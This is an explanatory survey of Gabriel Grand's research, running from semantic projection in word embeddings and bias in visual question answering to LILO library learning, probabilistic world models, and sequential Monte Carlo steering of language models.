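# Gabriel Grand: Research from Harvard to MIT

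## Harvard and the first papers: word meanings and questions about images

Gabriel Grand is a computer scientist and cognitive scientist who studies how language relates to knowledge of the world, and how language models reason better when combined with programs and probabilistic inference, which calculates how likely each possibility is given the evidence. He studied at Harvard. A February 2018 preprint lists him in the computer science department with a Harvard College address, and by June 2019 he was publishing from an alumni address. He has worked with Reverie Labs, a company that applies machine learning to drug discovery, and went on to graduate school at MIT. Jacob Andreas and Joshua Tenenbaum advised his master's thesis there, *Discovering Abstractions from Language via Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, which is about computers that write programs from descriptions in ordinary language.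 In November 2025, *Gabriel Grand*, his page in the directory of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), listed him as a PhD student.

### Language models and word embeddings

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations whose outcome depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts to reduce the network's errors. Given the words "she spread butter on the", a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, high for "bread" and low for "notebook". To generate text, a program picks a continuation according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Nobody supplies definitions, and whatever the model contains about butter or bread comes from text.

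When Grand's first project began in 2015, researchers who wanted a computer to represent meaning often used word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, learned from the words that appear near it in text. *What words can convey* (2022), an account of the project from the McGovern Institute, MIT's brain research institute, gives the example of "bread" and "apple", which both appear near "eat" and "snack", while "notebook" does not. An algorithm that tracks such patterns gives "bread" and "apple" similar lists. Since every list has the same length, each one also marks a point in a space, where words with similar uses are close together. GloVe, the embedding that Grand used, has 300 numbers per word and was learned from about 42 billion words of web text.

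Directions in this space also have meaning. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result near "queen". But none of the 300 numbers stands for anything a person could name, such as size or royalty. As Grand told the McGovern Institute, "we have no idea what any dimension means".

### Semantic projection

The distance between two words in an embedding measures only their overall similarity, but people compare things on separate features. Dolphins and alligators, for example, are about the same size, differ somewhat in intelligence, and differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Grand wanted to know whether an embedding also contains these separate comparisons. He was then an undergraduate researcher in the laboratory of Evelina Fedorenko, a cognitive neuroscientist who studies how the brain handles language. He worked with Idan Blank, a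 graduate student at the McGovern Institute, and Fedorenko and Francisco Pereira, then a researcher at Siemens Healthineers, supervised them. The four released a preprint, *Semantic projection*, in 2018, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version, *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, in 2022. Grand collected the human ratings and built the model with Blank, who ran the statistics and wrote the first draft.

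The method takes very little machinery. Choose three words for one end of a scale (large, big, huge) and three for the other (small, little, tiny). Subtract each "small" word's vector, its list of numbers, from each "large" word's vector. That gives nine differences, and their average is the size line. Then take any animal and compute the inner product of its vector with the line, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results:

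$$s = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\left(\text{large}_i - \text{small}_j\right), \qquad \text{score}(w) = w \cdot s$$

The score says how far along the line the animal falls. Geometrically, the animal's point drops straight onto the line, hence "projection". (Dividing by the length of the line would change the units of the score and nothing else.)

A made-up embedding with two numbers per word shows why this helps. In it, "small" is (1, 2) and "large" is (4, 3), so the size line is (3, 1). "Safe" is (4, 1) and "dangerous" is (3, 4), so the danger line is (−1, 3).

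| Animal | Vector | Size score | Danger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | (1, 0) | 3 | −1 |
| Dolphin | (3, 1) | 10 | 0 |
| Alligator | (2, 4) | 10 | 10 |

The dolphin's point is closer to the mouse's (a distance of 2.2) than to the alligator's (3.2). But the dolphin and the alligator fall at the same place on the size line and far apart on the danger line.

For the main test, the team chose nine categories: animals, clothing, professions, weather, sports, mythological creatures, cities, US states and first names. They paired these with 17 features, including size, speed, danger, wealth, religiosity and political leaning. Most of the 153 possible pairings make no sense, such as first names and temperature, so the team used their own judgment and a survey to select 56. For each pairing, 25 people recruited online rated every item on a sliding scale from 0 to 100. The ends of the scale were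 labeled with the same six words that defined the line in GloVe. The team dropped four pairings because the raters hardly agreed with one another, which left 52.

The median correlation between the projections and the average human rating was 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Nearly half the pairings were above 0.5. A second measure was how often the projection put two items in the same order as people did. The median was 65%, and chance would give 50%. Taking both measures together, the agreement was statistically significant for 32 of the 52 pairings. Since people disagree among themselves, no method could reach 1, and the team adjusted for that. The adjusted median was 0.61 in the preprint. The journal version used a stricter estimate of how far people agree, which lowered it to 0.52, meaning that projection captured about 27% of the variation it could have captured.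 Some of the information behind people's ratings is therefore in the word vectors, but much of it is either missing or can't be captured by a straight line.

The results varied widely by feature. The method recovered gender in all six categories the team tried, with correlations from 0.70 for animals to 0.94 for first names. The correlation for professions was 0.92, but there the method recovered a stereotype shared by the raters and the web text. It also worked for danger in every category, from 0.38 for sports to 0.79 for weather. It failed for cost in every category, with correlations of −0.16 for cities, −0.09 for clothing and 0.02 for states. For animals, it captured size (0.67) but not weight (0.07), which is odd because big animals are heavy. The anchor words may explain this, though the study did not test that explanation. The preprint's appendix sets "heavy", "fat" and "thick" against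 "light", "skinny" and "thin", and most of those words describe build more than mass.

Disagreement among the raters explains only a little of this unevenness. Grand and colleagues suggested another cause, that text should reflect a quality less strongly when speakers vary in the words they use for it or seldom write about it. They left this idea for later work.

The team ruled out two simpler explanations for the successes. The correlations did not come only from a few extremes, such as "whale" appearing near "huge" and "mouse" near "tiny". After the team removed the ten most extreme items from each of the 32 successful pairings, the median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47, in line with the drop in agreement among the raters themselves. Closeness to one end of the scale, such as "big", was not enough either, and gave a median correlation of 0.06. The method needs the difference between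 the two ends to separate size from everything else that "big" and "small" have in common.

Earlier methods had mostly learned to map vectors to features by training on human ratings. Semantic projection uses ratings only to check its output, so it is hard to argue that the knowledge came from outside the text. The newer networks ELMo and BERT, which give a word a different vector in each sentence, did not do better. The median correlation was 0.26 with ELMo and 0.42 with BERT.

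The paper also argues that people's mental dictionaries contain facts about the world, such as facts about size and danger. People keep track of which words occur together from early childhood, and those patterns are part of what they know about their language. Since the patterns contain such facts, the mental dictionary must contain them too. The last step is doubtful, because word statistics can contain information that people never extract, and the experiment measured vectors and ratings but not any process connecting them. Grand and colleagues claimed only that their result is consistent with the idea that people learn about the world this way. They pointed to people blind from birth, who know something about which colors are similar and can hardly have learned it by sight. They also stressed that an embedding has access only to the word "elephant" and its relations to other words, not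 to elephants themselves. Fedorenko and Grand returned to the subject years later as co-authors of Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues' *Elements of World Knowledge* (2025), a test of basic world knowledge in language models.

### Questions about images

After using semantic projection to find a surprising amount of knowledge in text alone, Grand turned to systems whose fault was relying on text alone. Visual question answering, or VQA, means answering a question about a picture, such as "What sport is this?" In *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, Grand and Belinkov (2019) studied why the VQA systems of the day often answered without making real use of the picture, and whether a popular fix worked. Yonatan Belinkov held posts at Harvard's engineering school and at MIT.

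In the first large VQA dataset, "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "yes" to 87% of those that begin "Do you see a". Training rewards correct answers however the network gets them, and the opening words of a question are much easier to use than a photograph. This shortcut works on the test as long as its questions follow the same patterns as the training questions.

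Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, built a test to expose systems that rely on common answers. They redivided the existing datasets so that answers common in training are rare in testing, which makes such systems do badly. In this version, called VQA-CP ("changing priors"), tennis might be the most common answer to sport questions in training and skiing the most common in the test. Later that year, Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee, in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, proposed a training method to remove this reliance. Grand and Belinkov analyzed that method.

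An ordinary VQA system encodes the image as numbers, encodes the question as numbers, merges the two and picks an answer. The method adds an adversary, a small extra network that receives only the encoded question and has to predict the answer from it. If the adversary succeeds, the encoding must be giving the answer away. During training, software works out how each weight should change to reduce the adversary's error, and the adversary's own weights change accordingly. When that signal passes back into the question encoder, its sign flips, so the encoder changes in the direction that makes the adversary's job harder. Meanwhile the encoder still has to serve the main system. Its weights therefore move to reduce

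$$L_{\text{VQA}} - \lambda L_{\text{ADV}}$$

where the first term is the main system's error, the second is the adversary's, and λ sets how much the adversary counts. The hope is for an encoding that is useless without the picture and useful with it.

Grand and Belinkov applied this to Pythia, the system that won the 2018 VQA challenge. They found that the reversed signal made training unstable, so they tried introducing it gradually. The best schedule left it out for the first 2,000 training steps, then increased it steadily over the next 4,000. The scores below are percentages for both versions of the dataset. "Familiar answers" means held-out questions with the same answer patterns as the training set.

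| Test | No adversary | Adversary | Adversary, introduced slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, shifted answers | 37.87 | 45.69 | 44.09 |
| Version 1, familiar answers | 65.79 | 46.94 | 46.45 |
| Version 2, shifted answers | 38.80 | 36.33 | 42.33 |
| Version 2, familiar answers | 67.76 | 50.63 | 56.90 |

The best results on shifted answers, 45.69 and 42.33, were records at the time, beating the 43.43 and 41.17 of Ramakrishnan and colleagues. The slow start made the method work on version 2 but did not help on version 1, probably because that dataset is more biased and the model learns the biases before the adversary is introduced. VQA-CP has no separate set of questions for tuning, so Grand and Belinkov, like their predecessors, chose their settings by the score on the shifted test, which inflates the best scores.

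The drawback appears in the rows for familiar answers, where the system lost 19 points on version 1 and 11 on version 2 even with the better setting. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had reported only small losses of this kind. Grand and Belinkov could not explain the gap but suspected differences in implementation.

The version 1 gain looks narrower still when the score is broken down by type of question. The adversary raised the score on yes/no questions from 42.58 to 77.64, but lowered it from 42.71 to 26.97 on questions with open answers, such as colors, kinds and objects. Counting was poor either way. The yes/no gain is also hard to interpret because "no" was the answer to roughly 90% of training questions beginning "Is there a", and the test reverses this. On those questions, the ordinary system scored 16.75 and the one with the adversary scored 93.41. Grand and Belinkov took the high score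 as a sign that the system had, to some degree, stopped relying on the wording. But a system that always said "yes" would also have done very well, so the scores alone don't show how much of the gain came from using the images.

Individual mistakes were consistent with the losses. When asked what animal was in a picture, the system answered "beach". It missed that mustard is yellow. In another case, it focused on a parrot's bright orange instead of the part of the image the question was about. A question's wording carries bias, but it also indicates that the answer should be an animal, and the adversary had damaged both kinds of information. Grand and Belinkov concluded that the method needed more work before it could be a viable solution. They proposed applying the adversary only to the first few words of a question, which carry most of the bias, and building test sets with milder shifts.

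Large vision-and-language networks have replaced these systems, as well as fixed word embeddings as the main way to represent meaning. The shortcut problem remains, and researchers have since tried other ways to address it. One approach deliberately trains a second model to be biased and combines it with the main model during training, so that the main model gains little from learning the same shortcut. Reich's dissertation, *The Role of VG in VQA Generalization and Shortcut Learning*, examined visual grounding, which is whether a system bases its answer on the relevant part of the image. It argues that the effect of grounding on scores had been so hard to measure because the tests themselves obscured it. Miyanishi (2025), in *Interpreting and Mitigating Presentation Biases in Vision-and-Language Transformers*, was still working on biases in the newer networks in September 2025.

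### Molecules

In industry, Grand applied the same idea, learning from unlabeled strings, to chemistry. *ChemBERTa* (2020), which he wrote with Seyone Chithrananda and Bharath Ramsundar, treats molecules as text, using SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of characters (ethanol is CCO). Laboratory measurements of how molecules behave are scarce, but SMILES strings are plentiful, so a network can first learn from the strings and then adapt to a small set of measurements. The sequel, *ChemBERTa-2* (Ahmad, Simon and colleagues, 2022), lists Grand under both Reverie Labs and MIT. It compared ways of learning from the strings, using up to 77 million compounds from PubChem, a public database, and reached results competitive with the best existing methods on MoleculeNet, a standard set of tests for predicting molecular properties.

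## The first years at MIT: programs as concepts and as meanings

By 2022 Grand was at MIT, where he studied in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science and received his master's degree in June 2023. The National Science Foundation and an MIT Presidential Fellowship supported him. The fellowship goes to 110 to 125 new graduate students a year, according to MIT Media Lab's *Four Media Lab students receive 2022 MIT Presidential Fellowship awards*.

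His two advisers came to language from different fields. Jacob Andreas is a computer scientist who, according to Central Square Theater's *Jacob Andreas*, works on systems that communicate in language and learn from human guidance. Joshua Tenenbaum is a cognitive scientist best known for theories of cognition as probabilistic inference in structured generative models, according to Science of Intelligence's *Josh Tenenbaum*. A generative model describes how a situation comes about, and inference works backwards from what someone has seen to what probably caused it. For example, someone who sees a wet street can infer that it rained, or that a street cleaner came by if the roofs are dry.

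Grand's papers from these years treat programs as concepts (such as a function that draws any polygon) and as the meanings of sentences (such as a line of code that records who won a match). He wrote most of them with Lionel Wong, then a graduate student in brain and cognitive sciences. Grand, Wong and William McCarthy share first authorship of a 2022 paper, *Identifying concept libraries from language about object structure*, according to MIT CSAIL's *Papers*, the publication list of Andreas's group.

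### Program synthesis and library learning

Program synthesis is the automatic writing of a program that meets a description or a set of examples. Given the pairs "cat → ct" and "open → pn", a synthesizer should find a program that deletes vowels. But a table listing those two words and their answers also fits, and it is useless for the next word. Synthesizers therefore look for the simplest program that works:

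$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi}\left[\log p(t \mid \pi) + \log p(\pi \mid \mathcal{L})\right]$$

Here π is a program, t is the task and 𝓛 is the library, the set of functions the synthesizer can build with. The first term is zero if the program gets every example right and minus infinity if it gets any wrong. The second term favors simpler programs. Every function in the library has a probability, and a program's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so each extra part lowers the score.

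The search is hard because there are so many candidates. With 20 functions, there are up to 3.2 million ways to choose a sequence of five and about 10 trillion ways to choose a sequence of ten. Even "vowel" is hard to reach from single letters, because choosing five alternatives from 26 letters gives almost 12 million combinations.

Library learning makes the programs shorter by finding code that recurs across solved tasks and turning it into reusable functions. Once "vowel" is one function, a program that deletes vowels needs only a few parts. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) presents a system that alternates between "wake" and "sleep" phases. It searches for programs that solve the tasks during the wake phase. During the sleep phases, it moves shared code into the library and trains a neural network on made-up programs to predict which functions a new task will need. DreamCoder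 can learn from a handful of examples, but learning a single subject area took more than two months of processor time, much of it used to rediscover what any programmer already knows.

Task descriptions in English contain some of that missing knowledge. In *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (2021), Wong, Kevin Ellis, Tenenbaum and Andreas added such descriptions to DreamCoder. Their system used a small translation model, which had to learn from scratch how words correspond to code. By then, large language models had learned a great deal about this from text and code on the internet.

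### LILO

In his master's thesis, Grand (2023) introduced LILO (Library Induction from Language Observations), which puts a large language model inside a library-learning loop. LILO is neurosymbolic: it combines neural networks with explicit symbols, in this case programs. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) then presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024.

Each round begins by giving the language model a prompt with the functions in the library, some solved tasks with their programs, and the description of a new task. The model writes several candidate programs, and the computer runs them to see which work. A slower, systematic search then goes through possible programs, with a neural network suggesting which functions to try. This search can find solutions unlike any in the prompt.

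Next comes compression, by an algorithm called Stitch. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, introduced it. Maddy Bowers and Theo Olausson were fellow PhD students, and Grand and Wong were among their co-authors. Stitch looks for the function that makes the whole collection of programs shortest, counting the function itself:

$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{f}\; |f| + \sum_{\pi \in \Pi} \left|\text{rewrite}(\pi)\right|$$

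The bars stand for length, and Π is the set of solved programs, each rewritten to use the new function wherever it fits. The table shows how the sum works for three drawing programs, with every name, number and division sign counted as one part.

| Shape | Original program | Parts | Rewritten | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | repeat 3 (forward 2, turn 360 / 3) | 8 | polygon 3 2 | 3 |
| Square | repeat 4 (forward 5, turn 360 / 4) | 8 | polygon 4 5 | 3 |
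| Hexagon | repeat 6 (forward 1, turn 360 / 6) | 8 | polygon 6 1 | 3 |

The three original programs have 24 parts in total. The shared function, "polygon n s", stands for "repeat n (forward s, turn 360 / n)" and has 8 parts. Together, the function and the three rewritten programs have only 17 parts. If the triangle were the only program, adding the function would raise the total from 8 to 11. A smaller function that draws one side and turns would reduce the total for all three programs only to 21.

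Stitch builds a function from the top down, leaving holes for the parts it has not chosen yet, as *AbstractBeam* (2024), a later paper on library learning, explains. "Repeat ?? (forward ??, turn ??)" fits all three programs above. If Stitch puts a 3 in the first hole, only the triangle program fits. A function that fits only one program once can't save more code than it adds, so Stitch skips every function that would have grown from that choice without trying it. Stitch is 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's compression method. In LILO it usually finishes in seconds, fast enough to rebuild the library from the original functions every round and discard early choices that turned out badly.

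However, Stitch gives its functions names such as "fn_42", and in early experiments the language model solved fewer tasks after receiving these functions than before. Grand and colleagues suspected that the anonymous names affected the model like deliberately scrambled code. "Language models prefer to work with functions that are named in natural language," Grand said in MIT EECS's *Natural language boosts LLM performance in coding, planning, and robotics*. They added a third step, AutoDoc, in which a language model sees examples of each function in use and writes a name and a short description. For example, "fn_42" matched a, e, i, o or u, and AutoDoc named it "vowel_regex". The next functions could then refer to it, so a consonant became "not vowel_regex", and a function for replacing consonants also got a readable name.

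The tests covered editing strings of letters, answering questions about scenes of simple objects, and drawing with Logo, a language in which commands move a pen around the page. The version of DreamCoder in the comparison also used language, and used Stitch for compression. OpenAI's Codex, a language model trained on code, wrote the programs for LILO. The figures are the average percentage of test tasks solved over three runs.

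| System | Strings | Scenes | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model alone | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model and systematic search | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| LILO without search or documentation | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| LILO without search | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| LILO | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

LILO had the best average in every domain, but its library contributed less to that result than the comparison with DreamCoder suggests. On strings, most of the gain came from the language model, which already had a concept of vowels. A language model with systematic search and no library came within half a point of LILO on strings and scenes. The gap was large only on drawing, at 11 points, and its size is uncertain because LILO's three drawing runs had a standard deviation of 22 points.

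Without systematic search, adding AutoDoc's names and descriptions raised the score by almost 10 points on strings and about 2 on scenes, but did nothing for drawings. The model with a documented library still did worse than the model with no library, by 13 points on strings and 11 on drawings, so AutoDoc recovered part of the performance lost to compression. Some of its descriptions were also wrong. It gave the polygon functions names that described looping and turning but didn't mention polygons, and it described one function as doubling a length that stayed constant.

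A second experiment gives better evidence for the libraries. Grand and colleagues froze each system's final library and ran a systematic search with it, without a language model or task descriptions. LILO's library solved 64.3% of string tasks, 92.6% of scene tasks and 41.1% of drawing tasks. DreamCoder's solved 41.6%, 91.6% and 30.6%. A third library, built by running Stitch once at the end on the solutions from the language model with search, solved 55.7%, 89.0% and 27.6%. Building the library during learning therefore worked better than extracting it afterwards, although the margins on scenes are small.

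Language-model search also had a cost advantage. One round cost about as much as 48 hours of DreamCoder's search on one processor. Robert Hawkins of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told MIT EECS that earlier methods tended to produce "lambda salads", heaps of unreadable functions. Hawkins did not work on LILO, but he had written the 2022 concept-library paper with Grand and Wong.

It is less clear how much a compressed library helps once a model can hold many solved examples in its prompt. The language model alone also improved from round to round, because its earlier solutions went into later prompts. Grand and colleagues described these accumulated solutions as a library without compression. They doubted that this approach would work for large collections of software, since models at the time often missed information in the middle of a long prompt. Their experiments used small specialized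 languages and did not test this. They left Python and other widely used languages for later work.

### Sentences as programs

*From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) proposed that understanding a sentence means translating it into a probabilistic program, and that thinking about it means running inference in that program. Wong and Grand were joint first authors.

A probabilistic program makes random choices, so it can produce a different result each time it runs. Over many runs, the results form a probability distribution. Such a program can serve as a world model, an explicit representation of a situation that a computer can simulate to predict what follows. The paper's main example is a tug-of-war tournament in which the stronger pull wins each match. The program gives each player a random strength, averaging 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and a random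 laziness, the chance that the player won't pull at full strength in a given match.

Codex translates the sentences. Its prompt contains the program and a few sample translations, followed by a new sentence. A statement such as "Josh won against Lio" becomes a condition that rules out simulated tournaments where Josh lost that match. A question becomes a query, which the computer answers from the tournaments that remain. Given that Josh had beaten Lio, then Alex, and then both of them together, the program estimated Josh's strength at a little less than one standard deviation above average. It gave a newcomer, Gabe, a 23.9% chance of beating him.

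Suppose Gabe then wins. He may be very strong, or Josh may have been lazy. A simpler model than the paper's makes it possible to work this out by hand. Say that Gabe is strong in 500 of 1,000 simulated worlds and weak in the other 500. Anyone beats Josh when he is lazy. When he isn't, a strong Gabe wins half the time and a weak Gabe never does. The computer keeps only the worlds in which Gabe won:

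| How often Josh is lazy | Wins by a strong Gabe | Wins by a weak Gabe | Chance that Gabe is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of matches | 275 | 50 | 85% |
| 80% of matches | 450 | 400 | 53% |

In the first row, a strong Gabe wins the 50 matches in which Josh is lazy and half of the other 450, for a total of 275. A weak Gabe wins only the 50 in which Josh is lazy. Beating a player who rarely tries is much weaker evidence of strength than beating one who always does. The full program likewise raised its estimate of Gabe's strength after a sentence saying that Josh was rarely lazy, and lowered it after one saying that he tended to slack off. This result follows from the model of the match, without a separate rule about excuses for losing.

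The method also works where some conclusions are certain and others only likely. In an example about a family, Charlie has two known children, Avery and Blake, and a grandchild, Dana. Either child could be Dana's parent. Learning that Blake has two children makes Blake more likely to be the parent, but learning that Dana is an only child then rules Blake out. The paper also has examples about objects on a table and people's goals and plans.

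This division of labor rests on the claim that people can think without language. Infants understand a good deal about objects and other people's goals before they can talk, and brain imaging shows that the network for language is separate from those for other kinds of thinking. Wong and colleagues argued that translating sentences into thoughts follows patterns that a learner can store and reuse, and language models are good at this. Thinking about a new situation often needs fresh calculation, so they assigned that kind of thinking to the program.

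Inference cannot correct a bad translation. If Codex wrote that Lio had beaten Josh, the program would calculate precise probabilities from a false premise. Codex also had to choose numbers for vague words. It turned "pretty strong" into a strength above 60 and "real slackers" into a laziness above 0.9, which are reasonable choices but not the only ones. The translation recorded that Lio and Alex lost, but left out the suggestion in "even working as a team" that they worked well together.

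Wong and colleagues replied that a translation needs to keep only what is "relevant to and compatible with the domain model". That is fair when the model contains everything that matters, but people had written the tug-of-war model by hand, and it could not represent players getting tired. Wong and colleagues therefore also had the language model write new concepts and whole new world models from descriptions. The paper presents all this through examples, with no systematic test of how often the translations are right. The inference method was also the simplest available and very wasteful. If the evidence occurs in one simulation out of 1,000, the computer discards 999 for every one it keeps.

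A broader objection is that a language model may not need a separate world model. Since people use language to express so much of their thinking, a network that predicts text well enough might have to learn how to think. In 2023 Wong and colleagues pointed out that language models could solve a problem but fail after a trivial change to it, and stated falsehoods as confidently as facts. They doubted that there would be enough data to fix these problems, or that more data and larger networks alone would fix them. But they accepted that the models sometimes seemed to approximate the right representations internally.

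Language models have become far more capable since then and now solve hard reasoning problems without being given an explicit world model, so the failures of 2023 are weak evidence about what such models can learn. But correct answers don't show how a network reached them, and probabilistic programs still have the advantage that people can read their assumptions and check their probabilities. MIT researchers have pursued both subjects. MIT CSAIL lists a 2025 paper by Belinda Li, Zifan Carl Guo and Andreas, *(How) do language models track state?*, and another by Wong, Tenenbaum, Andreas and others on building probabilistic models on demand.

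### Testing basic knowledge of the world

*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, which Grand co-authored with Fedorenko and others, tests what language models know about everyday situations without help from a program. Ivanova and colleagues wrote 4,374 items in 11 domains, from social relations to material properties.

Each item has two contexts and two conclusions. In one, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns either left or right, and the piano ends up either on his right or on his left. The test compares the probability that a model gives to the same conclusion after each context. A model gets full marks for an item if

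$$P(T_1 \mid C_1) > P(T_1 \mid C_2) \quad\text{and}\quad P(T_2 \mid C_2) > P(T_2 \mid C_1)$$

where each context C matches the conclusion T with the same number. One correct comparison earns half a point, so guessing scores 0.50. Because the test compares a sentence only with itself, a model gains nothing from the fact that some sentences are more common than others.

The team tested 20 models with publicly available weights, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and collected ratings from 1,262 people. People scored 0.95 overall, and the best model, Falcon-40B-Instruct, scored 0.80. The models did best on social interactions such as helping and hindering, averaging 0.86, and worst on spatial relations, averaging 0.62. The best model score on spatial relations was 0.75, compared with 0.96 for people. One small model, phi-1.5, beat people in a single domain, the physics of moving objects.

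Some of the models' success came from superficial patterns. They tended to do well where a simple comparison of word embeddings did well, which was not true of people. Changing only the names, objects and places in the items moved some models' scores by as much as 0.07. People also made mistakes, and often accepted that a bakery north of someone would be south of that person after they turned around.

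Spatial items often require tracking a situation as it changes, which is what an explicit world model is for, so the low scores fit the argument of *From Word Models to World Models*. But the domains also differed in wording and sentence length. Ivanova and colleagues found that both affected the scores, although the domain still mattered after accounting for them. The preprint dates from May 2024, and none of the 20 models is newer. Ivanova and colleagues also said the models might have scored higher if they had been able to reason step by step before answering.

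## Steering language models with probabilistic inference

In *From Word Models to World Models*, a language model translated sentences into a probabilistic program, and the computer ran inference on that program. Grand and several of the same collaborators also used inference to make a language model's text follow strict rules.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It doesn't normally go back and change earlier tokens, so when its output must follow a rule, it can reach a point where no natural continuation does. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of continuing "The Fed says" without any word longer than five letters. A common way to enforce such a rule is masking, which sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero before the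 model picks the next one. With masking, the model wrote "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". The piece "mortg" is allowed because it has five letters, but the obvious next piece, "age", would make the word too long.

One alternative is to generate many complete texts and discard those that break the rule, which is as wasteful here as it was for the tug-of-war program. Another is beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial texts at each step. It looks for the single most probable text, which tends to be very short. In the paper's example, it produced "The Fed says no". The model gives that ending a probability of only about 1 in 125,000, but any particular long ending is even less likely because the probability is spread over so many of them.

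### Particles and weights

Alexander Lew, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Grand and Vikash Mansinghka, all then at MIT, treated the problem as one of inference: what would the model write, given that the text obeys the rule? The answer is a probability distribution over texts:

$$g(x) = \frac{p(x)\,\Phi(x)}{Z}$$

Here p(x) is the model's own probability of writing the text x, and Φ(x) is 1 if the text follows the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Z is the probability that the model's text follows the rule without guidance, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

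Calculating g exactly would mean going through every possible text. Lew and colleagues approximated it with sequential Monte Carlo, a method that keeps many weighted guesses, called particles, and updates them as evidence arrives. Here, each particle is a partly written text. In every round, the computer extends each particle by a permitted token and multiplies the particle's weight by the share of the model's probability that fell on permitted tokens. It then resamples, drawing a new set of particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, so particles with high weights tend to be copied and those with low weights tend to be dropped.

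The table shows one round with made-up numbers. All four particles continue "The Fed says" and start with a weight of 1.

| Text so far | Next token | New weight | Share of total weight | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| costs are infl | . | 0.02 | 1% | 0.04 |
| it will buy | debt | 0.90 | 45% | 1.80 |
| rates may rise | again | 0.70 | 35% | 1.40 |
| it is still | early | 0.38 | 19% | 0.76 |

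After "costs are infl", the model puts 98% of its probability on pieces such as "ated", which would make the word too long. The mask forces the model to choose a different piece, so the weight falls to 0.02. A typical draw of four contains "it will buy debt" twice, the next two texts once each and the first not at all. The two copies then continue separately. Every new particle gets the average weight, 0.50, so the total stays the same.

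Masking alone would have kept the dead end. The dead end shows up in the weight one token late, when other particles can still replace it. With a single particle, the method is no better than masking, and if all four had got stuck, copying would not have helped. As the number of particles grows, the results approach the distribution g. Lew and colleagues used a variant that makes several copies of each particle before extending them, then reduces the set without keeping duplicates, which preserves variety. On the Fed example, it produced text beginning "it will buy $100B in debt per month".

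The team also released LLaMPPL, a Python library for writing such procedures as probabilistic programs. The programmer writes a "step" function that defines how to extend a particle. In this function, "sample" draws text from the model, "condition" eliminates a particle if a given statement about it is false, and "observe" forces a chosen token and multiplies the particle's weight by the probability the model gave that token. These commands can also be used to fill the blanks in a half-written sentence or find a continuation that is likely under two prompts at once. Since many particles begin with the same words, the library stores and reuses the model's calculations for those words, which keeps the amount of computation close to that of beam search.

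### Code, queries and molecules

The 2023 paper was a short workshop paper with a few demonstrations. João Loula of MIT led a much larger test with Benjamin LeBrun, Li Du and other colleagues, published in 2025 as *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*. They separated checks that take little computation from checks that take a lot. The computer can test every possible next token against a grammar, so grammar rules work as a mask. Running a program to see whether it crashes takes too much computation to repeat for every possible next token, so the computer runs only the code that each particle already contains and adjusts the particle's weight. For Python, each step adds a whole line instead of a token.

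The experiments covered four tasks: stating the goal of a block-stacking problem in a formal language, writing Python for data analysis, turning English questions into SQL database queries, and proposing drug-like molecules in SMILES, the notation Grand had used in *ChemBERTa*. Grand worked on testing and integrating the software, and on analyzing and presenting the molecule experiments. The Python task used a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters, and the other tasks used versions with 8 billion. Each run used ten particles. The scores are the fraction of correct answers, except for molecules, which are scored from 0 to 1 on a standard measure of drug-likeness.

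| Method | Goals | Molecules | Python | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Grammar mask only | 0.086 | 0.189 | not used | 0.559 |
| All checks, weights used only at the end | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
| All checks, with resampling | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

Part of the gain over the model alone comes from extra information. On the block-stacking task, for instance, the expensive check simulates a correct plan and tests whether the result fits the goal the model is writing. Comparing the last two rows is fairer because both use the same checks. Resampling helped a lot with goals and molecules, less with Python and not at all with SQL. On every task except goals, it also did at least as well with a tenth of the particles. The steered 70-billion-parameter model beat a version of Codex with 175 billion parameters on the Python task. The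 expensive checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

### DisCIPL

In these experiments, people wrote the checks and the steering procedure for each kind of task. *Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) introduced DisCIPL, which gives that job to a language model. A large planner model reads the user's request and writes a LLaMPPL program. The program then controls many copies of a small follower model, which write the text as particles. If the program crashes, the planner receives the error message and tries again, up to a limit. Grand was the primary author, built the software and ran the experiments. The paper was an oral presentation at a 2025 workshop on AI verification (ICLR, 2025).

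One request was for a sentence of exactly 18 words, with "Glasgow" as the fourth, "in" as the eighth and "and" as the eleventh. The program for it has four steps. In each of the first three, the follower writes freely up to the next required position, where the program inserts the required word. In the last step, the follower continues to the 18th word. Every finished particle therefore has the right words in the right places, and resampling only has to select the ones that read well. After the first step, for example, it kept "The students at Glasgow" and dropped "The big brown Glasgow".

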